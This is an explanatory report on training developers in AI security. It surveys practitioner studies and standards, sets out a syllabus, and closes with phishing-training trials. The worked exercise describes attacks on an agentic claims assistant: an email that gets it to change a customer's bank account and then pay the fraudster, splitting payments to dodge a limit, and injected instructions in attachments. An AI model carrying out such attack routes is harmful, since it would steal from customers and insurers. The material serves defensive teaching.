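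A second limit of €50,000 on each day's automatic payments would cap the loss at €200,000 over those four calendar days. Further claims would wait for a handler. After a storm, legitimate claims would also reach the limit, so a manager would need to be able to raise it after checking a sample of the payments.

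## Finding out what developers know and do about AI security

Suppose an auditor finds that the insurer's claims assistant has no daily limit on automatic payments. The developers may never have considered that a fault could repeat all weekend. Or they may have proposed a limit, only for their manager to say the launch came first, or the payment service may belong to a team they have no authority over. A course would help only if they hadn't thought of the risk. Anyone who plans security training therefore has to find out whether developers lack knowledge or instead lack time, tools, authority or a reason to act.

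Since 2020, researchers have studied some of what developers know and do about AI security, mostly by talking to people who train their own models. The researchers call their subject adversarial machine learning, which covers poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model misclassify them, and queries that extract a model or its training data.

### What practitioners knew between 2020 and 2022

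Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their models. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, and none was a start-up. These organisations should have been better prepared than most. Yet according to Kakkad and colleagues' summary of the results, most of their machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure AI systems.

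Practitioners at start-ups did no better in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021), which combined interviews with drawing tasks for 15 people at European start-ups. Most did not understand the subject well enough to secure a system in use. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) also found low awareness in an online survey. Later papers give the number of participants as either 72 or 83.

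These studies found a lack of knowledge, but they didn't establish whether it was why defences were missing. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) came closer to answering this in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 practitioners. People who already knew about machine-learning security differed from others in how much attacks concerned them. But the number of defences an organisation had was related to whether it had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. This suggests that companies spend money on protection when they feel threatened, whatever their developers know. The survey can't show which causes which, though, because a company with more defences may also notice more attacks.

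### Three barriers to defending a model

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked why practitioners leave their models undefended. They interviewed 21 people, mainly data scientists and data engineers, recruited on the freelancing platform Upwork without any mention of security. The interviewers first asked about each person's training and current project, to see whether anyone would bring up security unprompted. They then asked about security in general, and finally about attacks on models. Nearly half the participants had never heard of such attacks, and only one had implemented a defence. The researchers grouped the reasons for leaving models undefended into barriers to learning, judging risk and putting defences in place.

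Participants mostly learned what a project, certificate or degree required, which almost never included attacks on models. Their employers' security courses covered passwords, data access and phishing. Three participants had come across these attacks on models in university courses. All three could name at least one threat to real systems, but none could describe a defence concretely. Others had learned about the subject from podcasts and social media, or had struggled with research papers. Only one participant, who worked in the defence sector, had colleagues who specialised in securing machine learning.

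The second barrier was that participants couldn't tell whether their own systems were at risk. They routinely tested their models for accuracy, but only one had tested a model against an attacker, and nobody monitored for attacks. Some misunderstood what an attacker needs. One man's company let clients send inputs to its models over the internet. He believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to craft misleading inputs, but sending inputs through the normal service can be enough. Another participant, at a bank, relied on the security team to stop attackers before they reached the models, although a dishonest client could extract data through permitted queries.

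Several participants formed the same kinds of misconceptions while the interviewers were explaining the subject, and clearing them up took a detailed discussion. A ten-minute module on AI threats could therefore leave developers confident that a firewall protects them.

The remaining barrier was organisational. Data collectors often didn't know what others would build with the data, and model builders didn't know how it had been checked. Many had no contact with the security team. Responsibility was usually undefined, so some participants acted out of conscience, while others assumed that the security staff, the web developers or the company's owner would deal with it. Several said their projects left no time for defences. One thought adequate protection would take three or four very expensive specialists, and another said a bank would not accept a less accurate model because errors cost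 it money. None of the participants knew of any defensive tools, though several existed, and many said they would use one if it came with the libraries or cloud platforms they already used.

A course could supply the missing facts and correct the misconceptions, but it could not give anyone time, a budget or a contact in the security team. Even the lack of knowledge had an organisational cause, since nobody had required these people to learn about AI security. But removing the other obstacles wouldn't be enough either, because a developer who has never heard of a risk won't ask for time to reduce it.

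Mink and colleagues used their interviews to identify barriers, not count them, so the results can't show which barrier matters most. Freelancers may also have less contact with a security team than permanent staff do, so the study could overstate how isolated developers are. Participants described their own behaviour, and could easily have blamed deadlines for neglecting security.

Most of these people trained predictive models, whereas the insurer's developers rent a language model and connect it to other systems. The conflict between security and accuracy should matter less to the insurer's developers, because restricting the customer lookup to the open claim doesn't make the model worse at reading invoices. Unclear responsibility could matter more, because control of the claims assistant is divided among several parties.

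### A survey of 12 professionals

In 2026, Kakkad and colleagues published a survey of 12 professionals about their backgrounds and views. They concluded that education or work experience in security is associated with concern about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning is not. This conclusion would support security education more directly, but the survey's evidence doesn't support it.

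The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for very small samples. It should produce a p-value, the probability of a pattern at least as unusual as the observed one if background and opinion were unrelated. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a link. But the paper's calculations include only the probability of the exact pattern observed and leave out the other patterns that are equally or more unusual, so the values come out too low. Some also contain arithmetic errors. The complete test, applied to the counts in the paper's appendix, gives very different results:

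| Background | Value in the paper | Complete test |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience in security | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Work experience in machine learning | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in machine learning | 0.056 | 0.07 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.73 |

None of the corrected p-values is below 0.05, and the contrast between security education and machine-learning education disappears. Running several tests also makes a chance finding more likely. With six independent tests and no real links, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶).

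It's also unclear what the survey measured. The paper describes the outcome as concern about attacks, but the question it cites is whether machine learning is essential in today's computing, and its appendix labels the answers as views on how relevant security is to machine learning. If the appendix is right, only one of the seven people with security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without it, so the answers don't suggest that education made people more concerned.

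Even with a larger sample and correct calculations, the most important gap would remain, because developers' opinions about security don't show how securely they build. A developer can consider security extremely relevant and still build a lookup tool that returns every customer's record. To learn whether education changes practice, researchers would have to examine what developers build, preferably before and after a course, and compare them with a similar group that didn't take it.

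The participants' descriptions of their work are more useful than the statistics. Five of the 12 had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Seven kept up with new threats, and social media was the most popular source. Several wanted technical training for machine-learning engineers. None mentioned capture-the-flag exercises, which the same researchers tried out separately with students. The researchers recruited participants through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni network, so they were probably more interested in security than most developers.

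### When a coding assistant writes the first draft

Many developers now ask an AI tool to write code and then review the result. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, studied what this does to their attention to security. They interviewed 15 professional software engineers between November 2025 and January 2026, then watched 14 of them work with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each engineer chose a task, and one did all three:

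- add a function that lets users update their profile
- set up a new project
- fix a program that mixed up files when several people uploaded them at once

The instructions didn't mention security, but each task involved a security decision. In the profile task, for example, the program had to check that people could change only their own profile.

None of the 14 participants asked for anything related to security in their first prompt, including engineers who had just described the relevant flaws in the interview. (Elsewhere the paper gives the number who didn't ask as 12 of the 14.) Only two found security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the generated code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by entering that person's ID. The other finished the task, then asked the model whether any security concerns remained,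 and learned of a way to overload the service that he hadn't thought of.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that coding assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, and that this is not primarily a knowledge problem. The observed sessions partly support this, since the engineers knew more than they applied, and a quiz would have overestimated how securely they work. But the researchers also say that specific security knowledge helped the two engineers catch the flaws they found, so knowledge still mattered once someone stopped to check.

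The claim that the tools caused a shift is less certain. Nobody in the study worked without an assistant, and before such tools were common, Mink and colleagues had found practitioners who left security until last or ignored it. The evidence for a change over time comes from the engineers' own accounts. One said he no longer read the code line by line, and another blamed executives who pushed for AI tools without understanding their weaknesses. The setting may also have affected the results. One engineer was satisfied with the code he wrote in the study but said he wouldn't have been satisfied with it at work.

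The researchers found no sign that engineers with more experience, or more time spent working without AI, did better. Only two of the 14 participants succeeded, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The result doesn't show that experience is worthless, but employers still have reason to assess senior developers.

Some engineers had no formal guidance from their employers and had invented their own precautions, such as removing an agent's permission to write files or reviewing each change separately. Asking the model about remaining security concerns takes a few seconds, and a team lead could suggest it right away. But this only finds problems the model can detect, and a developer still needs to judge the answer.

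A request for "secure code" may not be enough either. According to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), developers get better results when they specify exact requirements, such as storing passwords only in scrambled form with random data added to each one. Most developers lack the security experience to write such requirements. Many of the engineers in the observed sessions, however, knew what to ask for but didn't think of it. The insurer may well employ both kinds of developer, and it can't tell from the code alone which kind wrote it.

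### Why training coverage says little

Employers often look first at the share of developers who have had training. *Secure coding for web applications* (Kiashemshaki, Jalili Torkamani and Mahmoudi, 2025) cites the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, as reporting that 53% of developers have never received training in secure coding. The figure concerns ordinary software, so it doesn't directly measure training on prompt injection or poisoned data. The share of developers trained to handle those threats is probably lower than 47%, because many secure-coding courses predate applications built on language models.

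The same review cites a 2024 survey by the security company Contrast Security, in which 53% of organisations admitted skipping security scans to release software sooner. Developers in these organisations may know that they should run the scans. The figures for missing training and time pressure come from different surveys, so they can't show how often the two problems occur together, but a planner who looked only at training coverage would miss the time pressure.

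High training coverage can be misleading if it counts general awareness courses. None of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed had learned about attacks on models from their courses.

Developers' opinions of their own code are not a good measure of its security. Bappy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Perry and others, in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. The developers who most need help could therefore score highest on a question like "How confident are you that your code is secure?"

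### A short needs assessment

The insurer can learn more by looking at its own developers' work for a few days than by running a general survey. The procedure below uses unprompted questions, as in the Upwork interviews, and observed tasks, as in the coding-assistant study.

1. Review recent designs. Take the last three changes to the claims assistant and note which outside text reaches the model, what its reply can trigger and which checks apply outside the model. Look through old tickets too, for safeguards that someone proposed but nobody built.

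2. Observe a task. Ask developers to add a realistic function with their usual tools, such as letting the assistant email customers about missing documents. Don't mention security. Note whether they limit the recipient to the address on file, and whether they do so from the start, during review or not at all. This should come before any interview, so that the questions don't remind them.

3. Ask about the result. Start with an open question, such as how someone could misuse the new function. If that produces nothing, describe an invoice with hidden instructions and ask what would happen. A developer who immediately explains the danger knew about it but didn't apply the knowledge. One who still thinks the mail server would block the message needs to learn how the attack works.

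4. Ask what blocked the fix. For each weakness in the existing designs, find out whether anyone noticed it, who could have approved a change and how long the work would have taken. Compare the answers with tickets and project plans, because "we had no time" is an easy explanation. If nobody ever asked for the time, the developers may not have recognised the problem.

5. Sort the gaps by cause, as in the examples below.

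| What the insurer finds | Main cause |
|---|---|
| A developer can't explain how an invoice could trigger an email, even after a hint | Knowledge |
| A developer explains the risk when asked, but didn't consider it during the task | Knowledge that the working routine doesn't bring into use |
| Developers proposed a daily payment limit, but the project manager postponed it twice | Organisation: time and priorities |
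| Developers wanted a restricted lookup, but the customer database offers only one login with full access | Organisation: tools and authority |
| Developers and claims managers each thought the other group was monitoring payments | Organisation: responsibility |

The insurer should tell its developers that the results won't affect their performance reviews, or they will hide what they don't know. It should also observe enough people. If three in ten developers have a particular gap, a random group of five has a 17% chance of including none of them (0.7⁵), while a group of ten has a 3% chance. The design review partly compensates for a small group, because it covers the work of people who weren't observed.

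Many weaknesses will have more than one cause. Suppose the developers didn't realise that an unrestricted lookup was dangerous, and the database team would have refused them a restricted login anyway. If the insurer only trains the developers, they will ask for the restricted login and be refused. The insurer should first get the database team to agree to provide it, and then teach the developers when to use it.

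## What security training for AI developers should contain

Once the insurer knows which gaps come from missing knowledge, it has to decide what to teach. Several official documents call for AI security training, but most are voluntary and none provides a syllabus.

### What official documents ask for

Organisations that follow the UK government's Code of Practice must include AI security in their security training and update that training when new threats emerge (provision 1.1). They must also tailor it to each person's role (1.1.1) and train developers in secure coding and system design for AI (1.2.2). The Code is voluntary, so the word "shall" in these provisions marks what an organisation must do only if it chooses to follow the Code.

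The government wrote the Code as the basis for an international standard. The European standards organisation ETSI (2025) completed that standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025 and kept the wording of the three provisions. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies do not have to follow the standard unless a law or contract requires them to.

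In the United States, NIST maintains the NICE Framework, a catalogue of cybersecurity jobs and the tasks, knowledge and skills they involve. Employers can use it to write job descriptions and plan courses. The current version, 2.1.0, dates from 3 December 2025, according to NIST's *NICE Framework*. One of its competency areas is AI security, which an earlier version, reproduced by CISA, defines as the ability to protect AI from cyberattacks, keep it adequately contained and counter malicious uses. Because it includes containment, this definition is closer to what the insurer's developers need than the UK wording, which concentrates on vulnerabilities in algorithms, models and software. NIST also intends to add AI-related tasks to the framework's job descriptions.

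NIST is separately writing a Cyber AI Profile, which adds AI to its general guidance on managing cybersecurity risk. KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the draft as voluntary but says regulators might use it as a benchmark. As of May, the roadmap in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) still listed a public draft and a final version as upcoming.

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The first proposal for the 2026 reform known as the Digital Omnibus would have removed this duty, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping a weaker form of it (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Since 27 July 2026, companies have had to take measures that support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI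 systems for them. They don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Lawyers call this kind of duty an obligation of means.

The amount of effort Article 4 requires is still somewhat unclear. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that an AI Board will develop recommendations and common objectives. A general course on how AI works and where it goes wrong might well satisfy the article, so an insurer could comply without teaching any of its developers to restrict what an agent can do.

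The UK and ETSI provisions are more specific about developers, but they still don't list what a course should teach. ETSI's implementation guide from May 2025 gives examples for different kinds of organisation, and it allows small ones to train developers through coding standards, code reviews and mentoring. The insurer can therefore follow the standard without a classroom course, and reviews of real work may suit an experienced team better.

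### What one university course covered

*SecureAI* (Nazari, Chan-Tin and colleagues, 2026) describes a course at Loyola University Chicago for people who work with AI. The first version ran from May to October 2024 and had 12 workshops, each with an hour of lecture or panel discussion and an hour of practical work. The second version, in early 2025, combined the 12 workshops into six weekly ones.

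Three of the 12 labs covered adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Participants attacked models whose weights they knew and models they could only query, then tried defences. One attack they used calculates how a small change to each number in the input would affect the model's error, then shifts every number in the direction that increases the error. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to notice.

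Three more labs covered federated learning, bias and ways to explain a model's decisions. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model by exchanging updates to its weights instead of their data. These three subjects and adversarial examples together took up half of the 12 hours of lab time. Access controls were one of three activities in a single lab on secure deployment.

The threats in ETSI's guide show how well this fits an application like the claims assistant:

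| Subject | SecureAI's labs | Relevance to the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs that cause misclassification | Three labs | High only if a model also judges photos of damage |
| Extraction of private training data | One lab, on federated learning | Limited while the insurer rents its main model |
| Data poisoning and compromised components | No dedicated lab, though lectures covered poisoning | High |
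| Prompt injection | None listed | High |
| Excessive agency, meaning that a system can do more than its job requires | Access controls, in part of one lab | High |
| Bias | One lab | Important for fair claims decisions, but mostly a separate subject from security |

The labs don't cover prompt injection, though the lectures or case studies may have. The omission is surprising because Nazari and colleagues cite research that criticises traditional training for leaving it out. The course dates from 2024, when fewer companies had connected language models to tools. It would suit a team that trains its own image classifier better than it would suit the insurer's developers.

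Shortening the course may have made the imbalance worse. Nazari and colleagues write that both versions kept the same core content, but the evaluator's account of the shorter version lists an overview, then weeks on privacy, fairness, transparency, model weaknesses and case studies. It lists no week on secure development or deployment, although the other weeks may have included some of this material.

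### Using OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a Top 10 list of risks for applications that use language models. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first and lists excessive agency separately. OWASP also maintains the AI Exchange, a broader reference on threats and controls. ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems and groups them by the attacker's goal at each stage.

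ETSI's guide suggests the Top 10 for a chatbot built on a rented model, and the AI Exchange and ATLAS for a fraud detector that a company trains further itself. The claims assistant resembles the first case, so its developers could start with the Top 10 and use ATLAS when they want to follow an attack through several steps.

A course should teach how the Top 10 entries combine, which students wouldn't learn by memorising definitions. The leak of the neighbours' bank details involved three entries: prompt injection, excessive agency and the disclosure of sensitive information. Restricting the lookup tool would have been enough to prevent it.

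It's probably better for developers to draw their own threat model first and then use the Top 10 to find what they missed. If they start with the list, they may look only for its ten entries. The lists also change. ETSI recommends that large organisations review their training material at least once a year, and that smaller ones discuss major developments, such as a new edition of the Top 10, when they appear.

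### A core syllabus

ETSI's standard is more useful as a source for a syllabus if the insurer looks beyond the training provisions. Later provisions require developers to analyse threats, assess outside components, limit an AI system's permissions, keep records, test and prepare for recovery. Each can become a practical task:

1. Draw a threat model. Learners draw the application and mark every place where outside text, data or code enters, and every action that a model's reply can trigger. For each route, they note who could use it and the worst likely result. A colleague should be able to use the drawing to work out where a false price list would end up. The standard's examples of threats to consider are data poisoning and two ways of learning about a model's training data from its answers. The insurer's developers need to add prompt injection.

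2. Vet a model file. Learners receive three search models and must accept, convert or reject each. One is a safetensors file from the organisation that trained it. Another is a pickle copy from an unknown user. The last is in safetensors format but needs the publisher's own Python code, which catches anyone who has learned only that safetensors is safe. Learners record the version and hash of the model they choose, and explain why these checks wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

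3. Trace data. Learners start with a wrong answer from the assistant and find the document behind it, who added it and when. Then they work forwards to find every other claim that the document affected. If the records are too poor for this, they list the missing fields. For public training data, ETSI recommends recording at least the source and the time of collection.

4. Restrict an agent's tools. Learners rewrite the permissions of an assistant that can do too much, without preventing it from doing its job. The worked exercise below is an example.

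5. Test for injection. Learners put a harmless instruction into an email, an attachment and a stored document, such as a request to send a test word to a test address. They record separately whether the model asked for the forbidden action and whether the application carried it out.

6. Log and recover. Learners investigate a simulated incident, switch off the assistant, process urgent claims by hand and restore a clean version. ETSI suggests logging the search terms and documents behind each answer and keeping old versions of the system prompt. Logs also contain customers' personal data, so learners have to decide what to leave out and who may read the rest.

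The injection unit should also teach developers to test the assistant's permissions separately from the model. If an injection has a 5% chance of succeeding each time, ten independent attempts will all fail 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the developers may wrongly conclude that the assistant is safe. They should therefore replace the model with a short program that always requests the forbidden action. If the email tool still sends the message, the permissions are wrong, even if the real model never follows the injected instructions. This test gives the same result every time, so developers can run it automatically after every change.

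At two hours per unit, the training would take 12 hours, the same as six of SecureAI's two-hour workshops. Participants should spend most of that time on the tasks. The insurer should also provide a working environment in advance, because SecureAI's evaluator found that some participants couldn't unzip a file, and one complained about having to pay for computing power. Nazari and colleagues recommend checking participants' skills beforehand or giving them a preparatory module.

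### Which choices rest on evidence

The emphasis on permissions has the best support. Adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, including filters, while a fixed limit on a tool works the same way however the attacker words the email. This is also a reason to depart from ETSI's guide, which recommends teaching chatbot engineers to validate inputs to protect against prompt injection. Input validation works well for a date field, because a program can reject anything that isn't a date, but an email to a claims department can contain almost any text. The course should still mention filters as an extra layer of defence.

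Good evidence also supports including a unit on compromised components, since attackers have repeatedly distributed malicious packages to developers. Most of the evidence on poisoned data comes from experiments. The data unit is worth keeping mainly because the records developers use to investigate poisoned data also help them investigate ordinary mistakes, such as an outdated policy document.

The evidence for ending each unit with a task is indirect. Bappy and colleagues found that the engineers they observed knew more than they applied, but the study didn't compare practical exercises with lectures, so it doesn't show that exercises teach developers to do better.

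The advice to tailor training to each role rests on expert judgement. The sources ETSI lists for its training provisions are mainly other organisations' frameworks and guidance. In the UK government's consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan for a code and a standard, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures measure agreement among people who chose to respond, not whether such training prevents attacks.

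The order and length of the units and the marking scheme below are also matters of judgement. Only 16 people completed the two versions of SecureAI, which is too few to settle these choices. The insurer should treat the 12 hours as a starting point and drop any unit that teaches a task its developers can already do.

The course leaves out fairness and federated learning based on a judgement about this application. The insurer still has to check whether the assistant treats some groups of customers worse than others, but it can do this outside the security course. It doesn't need federated learning unless it trains a model jointly with other insurers.

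### Changing the syllabus for each role

For a chatbot, ETSI's guide suggests secure coding for engineers, governance and incident response for heads of security, threat modelling for risk officers, and the maintenance of security controls for IT operations. The insurer could adapt the core syllabus along similar lines:

| Role | Time | Emphasis | Final task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application engineers | 12 hours | All six units | Redesign the claims assistant's permissions |
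| Data scientists | 12 hours | Model files, data records and attacks on trained models | Find every model trained on a suspect batch of claims and restore the last clean version |
| Operators | 6 hours | Threat models, permissions, logs and recovery | Run the claims department without the assistant during a simulated incident |
| Managers | 2 hours | Reading a threat model, assigning responsibility | Decide on a proposed safeguard that delays some claims, and name who may switch the assistant off |

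Data scientists would benefit most from SecureAI's material. If the insurer trains a model to estimate damage from photos, a customer could alter a photo to get a higher estimate. If a model is trained on stored claims, an attacker might also be able to work out whether a certain person's claim was among them. Data scientists should practise both attacks on a test model, since people who have only heard them described often misunderstand what an attacker needs.

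Operators need less training in programming but more practice making decisions under time pressure. In the incident at OpenAI, staff received an alert and let the tests continue. An exercise for operators should therefore include an alert that seems to have an innocent explanation. They have to decide what evidence would confirm the explanation and whether to switch off the assistant while they wait for that evidence.

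The managers' session is short because managers don't have to build anything, but the course may achieve little without it. Better coding won't help if a project manager keeps postponing the payment limit or the database team refuses to provide a restricted login. Managers should therefore work with a real request from their own developers and approve it, reject it or ask for specific further information before the session ends.

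ETSI's training provisions also apply to the people who control the data. The underwriters and the contractor who maintain the insurer's documents need perhaps an hour of training on who can write to which folder and how to report a document they don't recognise.

### A worked exercise on the claims assistant

This exercise is for application engineers and takes about 90 minutes. Learners receive a two-page description of a claims assistant that settles small claims without a handler. It can do the following:

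- look up any customer by name, address or policy number
- change any field in a customer's record, because customers often report a new address or bank account
- read and write every document in the policy store, where it saves notes on unusual claims
- send emails with attachments to any address
- pay up to €2,000 at a time to the bank account in the customer's record

All five tools use the same login. The system prompt tells the model never to disclose personal data or follow instructions in emails. The log contains only the final decision on each claim.

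Learners also receive four test emails. The first is an ordinary claim, and the second is a claim with a missing invoice. The third is a request for the insurer to pay into a new bank account, and the fourth has an attachment with a harmless hidden instruction.

They begin by drawing the design and marking where outside text enters. Then they look for at least one way to misuse each tool, and at least one attack that needs two tools. Most will probably notice quickly that the email tool can send data to a stranger. The payment tool looks safer, because it pays only to the account in the customer's record. But a fraudster can get around this:

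1. The fraudster writes in the name of a real customer, gives her policy number and claims €1,900 for a burst pipe. The email mentions that she has changed banks and gives a new account number.

2. The model asks to update the customer's bank account, and the assistant does so.

3. The model asks to pay the claim. The payment service compares the account with the one in the record, finds that they match and pays the fraudster.

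The email contains no hidden instructions, so a filter for prompt injections has nothing to find. Customers do change banks, and the insurer wanted the assistant to perform each of these actions. The flaw is that the payment service checks the account against a record that the assistant can edit. Limiting emails to the address on file would fail for the same reason if the assistant could change that address first. Learners should therefore ask who can change the data that each check relies on.

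Another fault in the payment tool is that it limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments per claim. The assistant could settle a €9,000 claim, which should go to a handler, with four payments of €2,000 and one of €1,000.

Learners then rewrite the permissions. A good answer might look like this:

| Tool | Revised permission |
|---|---|
| Customer lookup | Returns only the record for the open claim, without bank details, which the payment service can read for itself |
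| Record changes | Can propose a new postal address or telephone number for a handler to approve, but can't change the email address or bank account |
| Policy store | Can read approved policy documents but not write anything |
| Email | Sends prepared messages to the address on file, without attachments |
| Payment | Makes one payment of up to €2,000 per claim, within a daily limit, and refers the claim to a handler if the bank account changed in the last 30 days |

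Each tool also gets its own login, so a fault in the email tool doesn't expose the payment service. The notes on unusual claims go to a separate folder that the assistant can't search, and a handler decides whether any belong in the policy store. Customers who change banks log in to the insurer's website and enter the new account there.

The new payment rule delays some honest customers. If the assistant settles 300 claims a week and 2% of the claimants have recently changed their bank account, handlers have to check six more claims a week. Learners should include an estimate like this in their answer, because a manager will ask for it. They should also say what the new permissions don't prevent, such as a customer submitting a forged invoice for €1,500 or the model misreading the policy.

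Finally, learners run the four test emails and then the replacement program that requests forbidden actions. The ordinary claim must go through, and the incomplete one must produce a request for the missing invoice. The request to pay into a new account must not change the record. For each action, the log should show which email and documents the model had received, what it requested, and whether the tool allowed it.

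An instructor could mark the exercise out of 20:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| The drawing shows every place where outside text enters, including attachments and stored documents | 3 |
| The learner explains how an account change and a payment combine into a theft | 4 |
| The tools or other software outside the model enforce the new limits | 5 |
| Ordinary claims still go through | 3 |
| The tests include a forbidden request to each tool | 3 |
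| The log is good enough to find the cause of a bad payment and any others like it | 2 |

To pass, a learner needs 14 points and must also block every way that an email alone can redirect money or send personal data to a stranger. Without the second requirement, a learner who overlooked the account change could still pass with 16 points. A learner who only adds a stricter sentence to the system prompt gets none of the five points for enforcement. A learner who removes the payment tool would prevent the theft but lose the three points for ordinary claims.

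Colleagues will soon share the answers, so the instructor needs other versions of the exercise, with the same fault in a different setting. One could be a hotel's booking assistant that sends door codes only to the phone number on file but can also change that number. A learner who has understood the claims exercise should find the fault without being told there is one.

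## Whether general awareness programmes change behaviour at work

The insurer probably already gives all its staff a yearly security course and sends them simulated phishing emails. A manager who has to approve 12 more hours of training for developers could reasonably ask what these programmes have achieved. Researchers have tested them on a large scale, because a company can send the same email to thousands of people and record every click.

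### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organisation. Each month for eight months in 2023, every employee received one of ten different phishing emails. Employees failed if they clicked the link in the email. The researchers didn't measure whether they would also have entered a password.

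The trial tested embedded training, in which people who click go straight to a page that tells them they failed a test and teaches them what to look for. The organisation randomly divided its employees into five groups of about 3,950. Those who clicked received one of the following, depending on their group:

- an error page that didn't mention phishing (the control group)
- a fixed page of general advice
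- a fixed page that pointed out the warning signs in the email they had just clicked
- a general question-and-answer exercise
- a question-and-answer exercise about the email they had just clicked

Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group and 12.0% of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the odds of failing by 9.5%. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, but the benefit is small. If an attacker sends an email of average difficulty to 20 employees who decide independently, training lowers the chance that at least one clicks from 95% to 92% (1 − 0.862²⁰ and 1 − 0.880²⁰).

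The choice of email mattered far more. A message about resetting an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. A company that tested its staff with the vacation email in January and the password email in June could report a drop of 29 percentage points even if nobody had learned anything. Passing one test was also weak evidence that an employee would keep passing, since 56% of employees clicked at least once during the eight months.

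Employees also had to take a separate security course every year. There was no untrained group to compare them with, so Ho and colleagues checked whether people who had taken the course recently clicked less. They found no significant relationship. The estimated odds of clicking fell by 0.2% for every additional 30 days since the course, whereas one would expect them to rise if the course had worked and its effect had faded.

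This comparison would not detect a benefit that lasted all year without fading, or one that disappeared within days. The first seems unlikely, because earlier studies found that people forget such lessons within months, and the second would be of little use to an employer.

### People who finish a lesson

Most people spent very little time on the embedded training. Depending on the format, 37% to 51% of visits were recorded as lasting zero seconds, although software that blocks scripts may account for some of these. More than three quarters of all visits lasted less than a minute, and people completed the lesson in 24% of them. Repeat visitors finished about as often as first-time visitors, so boredom with the lessons doesn't explain the low rate. Because only people who clicked saw a lesson, about 90% of employees received no training in a typical month.

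People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who received one but did not complete it. The organisation randomly assigned people to a type of lesson, but they decided for themselves whether to complete it. Those who did may have been more careful or less busy to begin with, so requiring everyone to finish might not have the same effect.

Suppose the lesson teaches nothing, but careful people finish it and click on 10% of later emails, while hurried people close it and click on 12.5%. Finishing the lesson would then appear to make people 20% less likely to click.

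Ho and colleagues argue that this kind of self-selection probably isn't the whole explanation, because people who completed the fixed pages did no better than those who closed them. This is reasonable, but an interactive lesson is harder to finish because people had to answer every question, whereas on a fixed page they only had to reach a button at the end. People completed the general fixed page in 32.6% of visits but the general exercise in only 15.6%, so those who finished the exercise may have been unusually careful.

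Comparing whole groups avoids self-selection. The average click rate was 12.0% for the two interactive groups and 12.1% for the two fixed-page groups. But so few people finished the exercises that even a real benefit would barely change these averages. To detect such a benefit, researchers would need a trial in which nearly everyone completes the lesson.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for companies that analyse their own phishing tests. It covers 17 campaigns that a US university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email, and therefore saw a training page, clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. People who click once are more likely to click again anyway, so this gap doesn't show that the training doubled the risk. After adjusting for such differences, Hydari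 and colleagues estimate that the click and the page together raised the risk by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, compared with a raw gap of 10.8. They can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click, because everyone who clicked also saw the page.

### Three other field trials

Researchers at ETH Zurich ran two trials with a large partner company. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested embedded training for 15 months, and *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) tested several variations over six weeks. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied a US financial technology company that trained employees before testing them.

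| Trial | Employees | Tests | Clicked with training | Clicked without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | One email a month for eight months | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Lain and colleagues, 15 months | 14,733 | Eight emails | About 6.1% | About 5.2% |
| Lain and colleagues, six weeks | 4,554 | Three emails | 12.6% of people who had failed a test clicked on all three | 15.0% of people who had failed a test clicked on all three |
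| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | One email within three months of training | 10.5% | 9.8% |

In the 15-month trial, training seems to have made people less careful. The trained half of the participants took 27% more dangerous actions, such as entering a password, than the other half. A follow-up survey suggested a possible reason. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative. Reading the page was voluntary, and compulsory training might have had a different effect.

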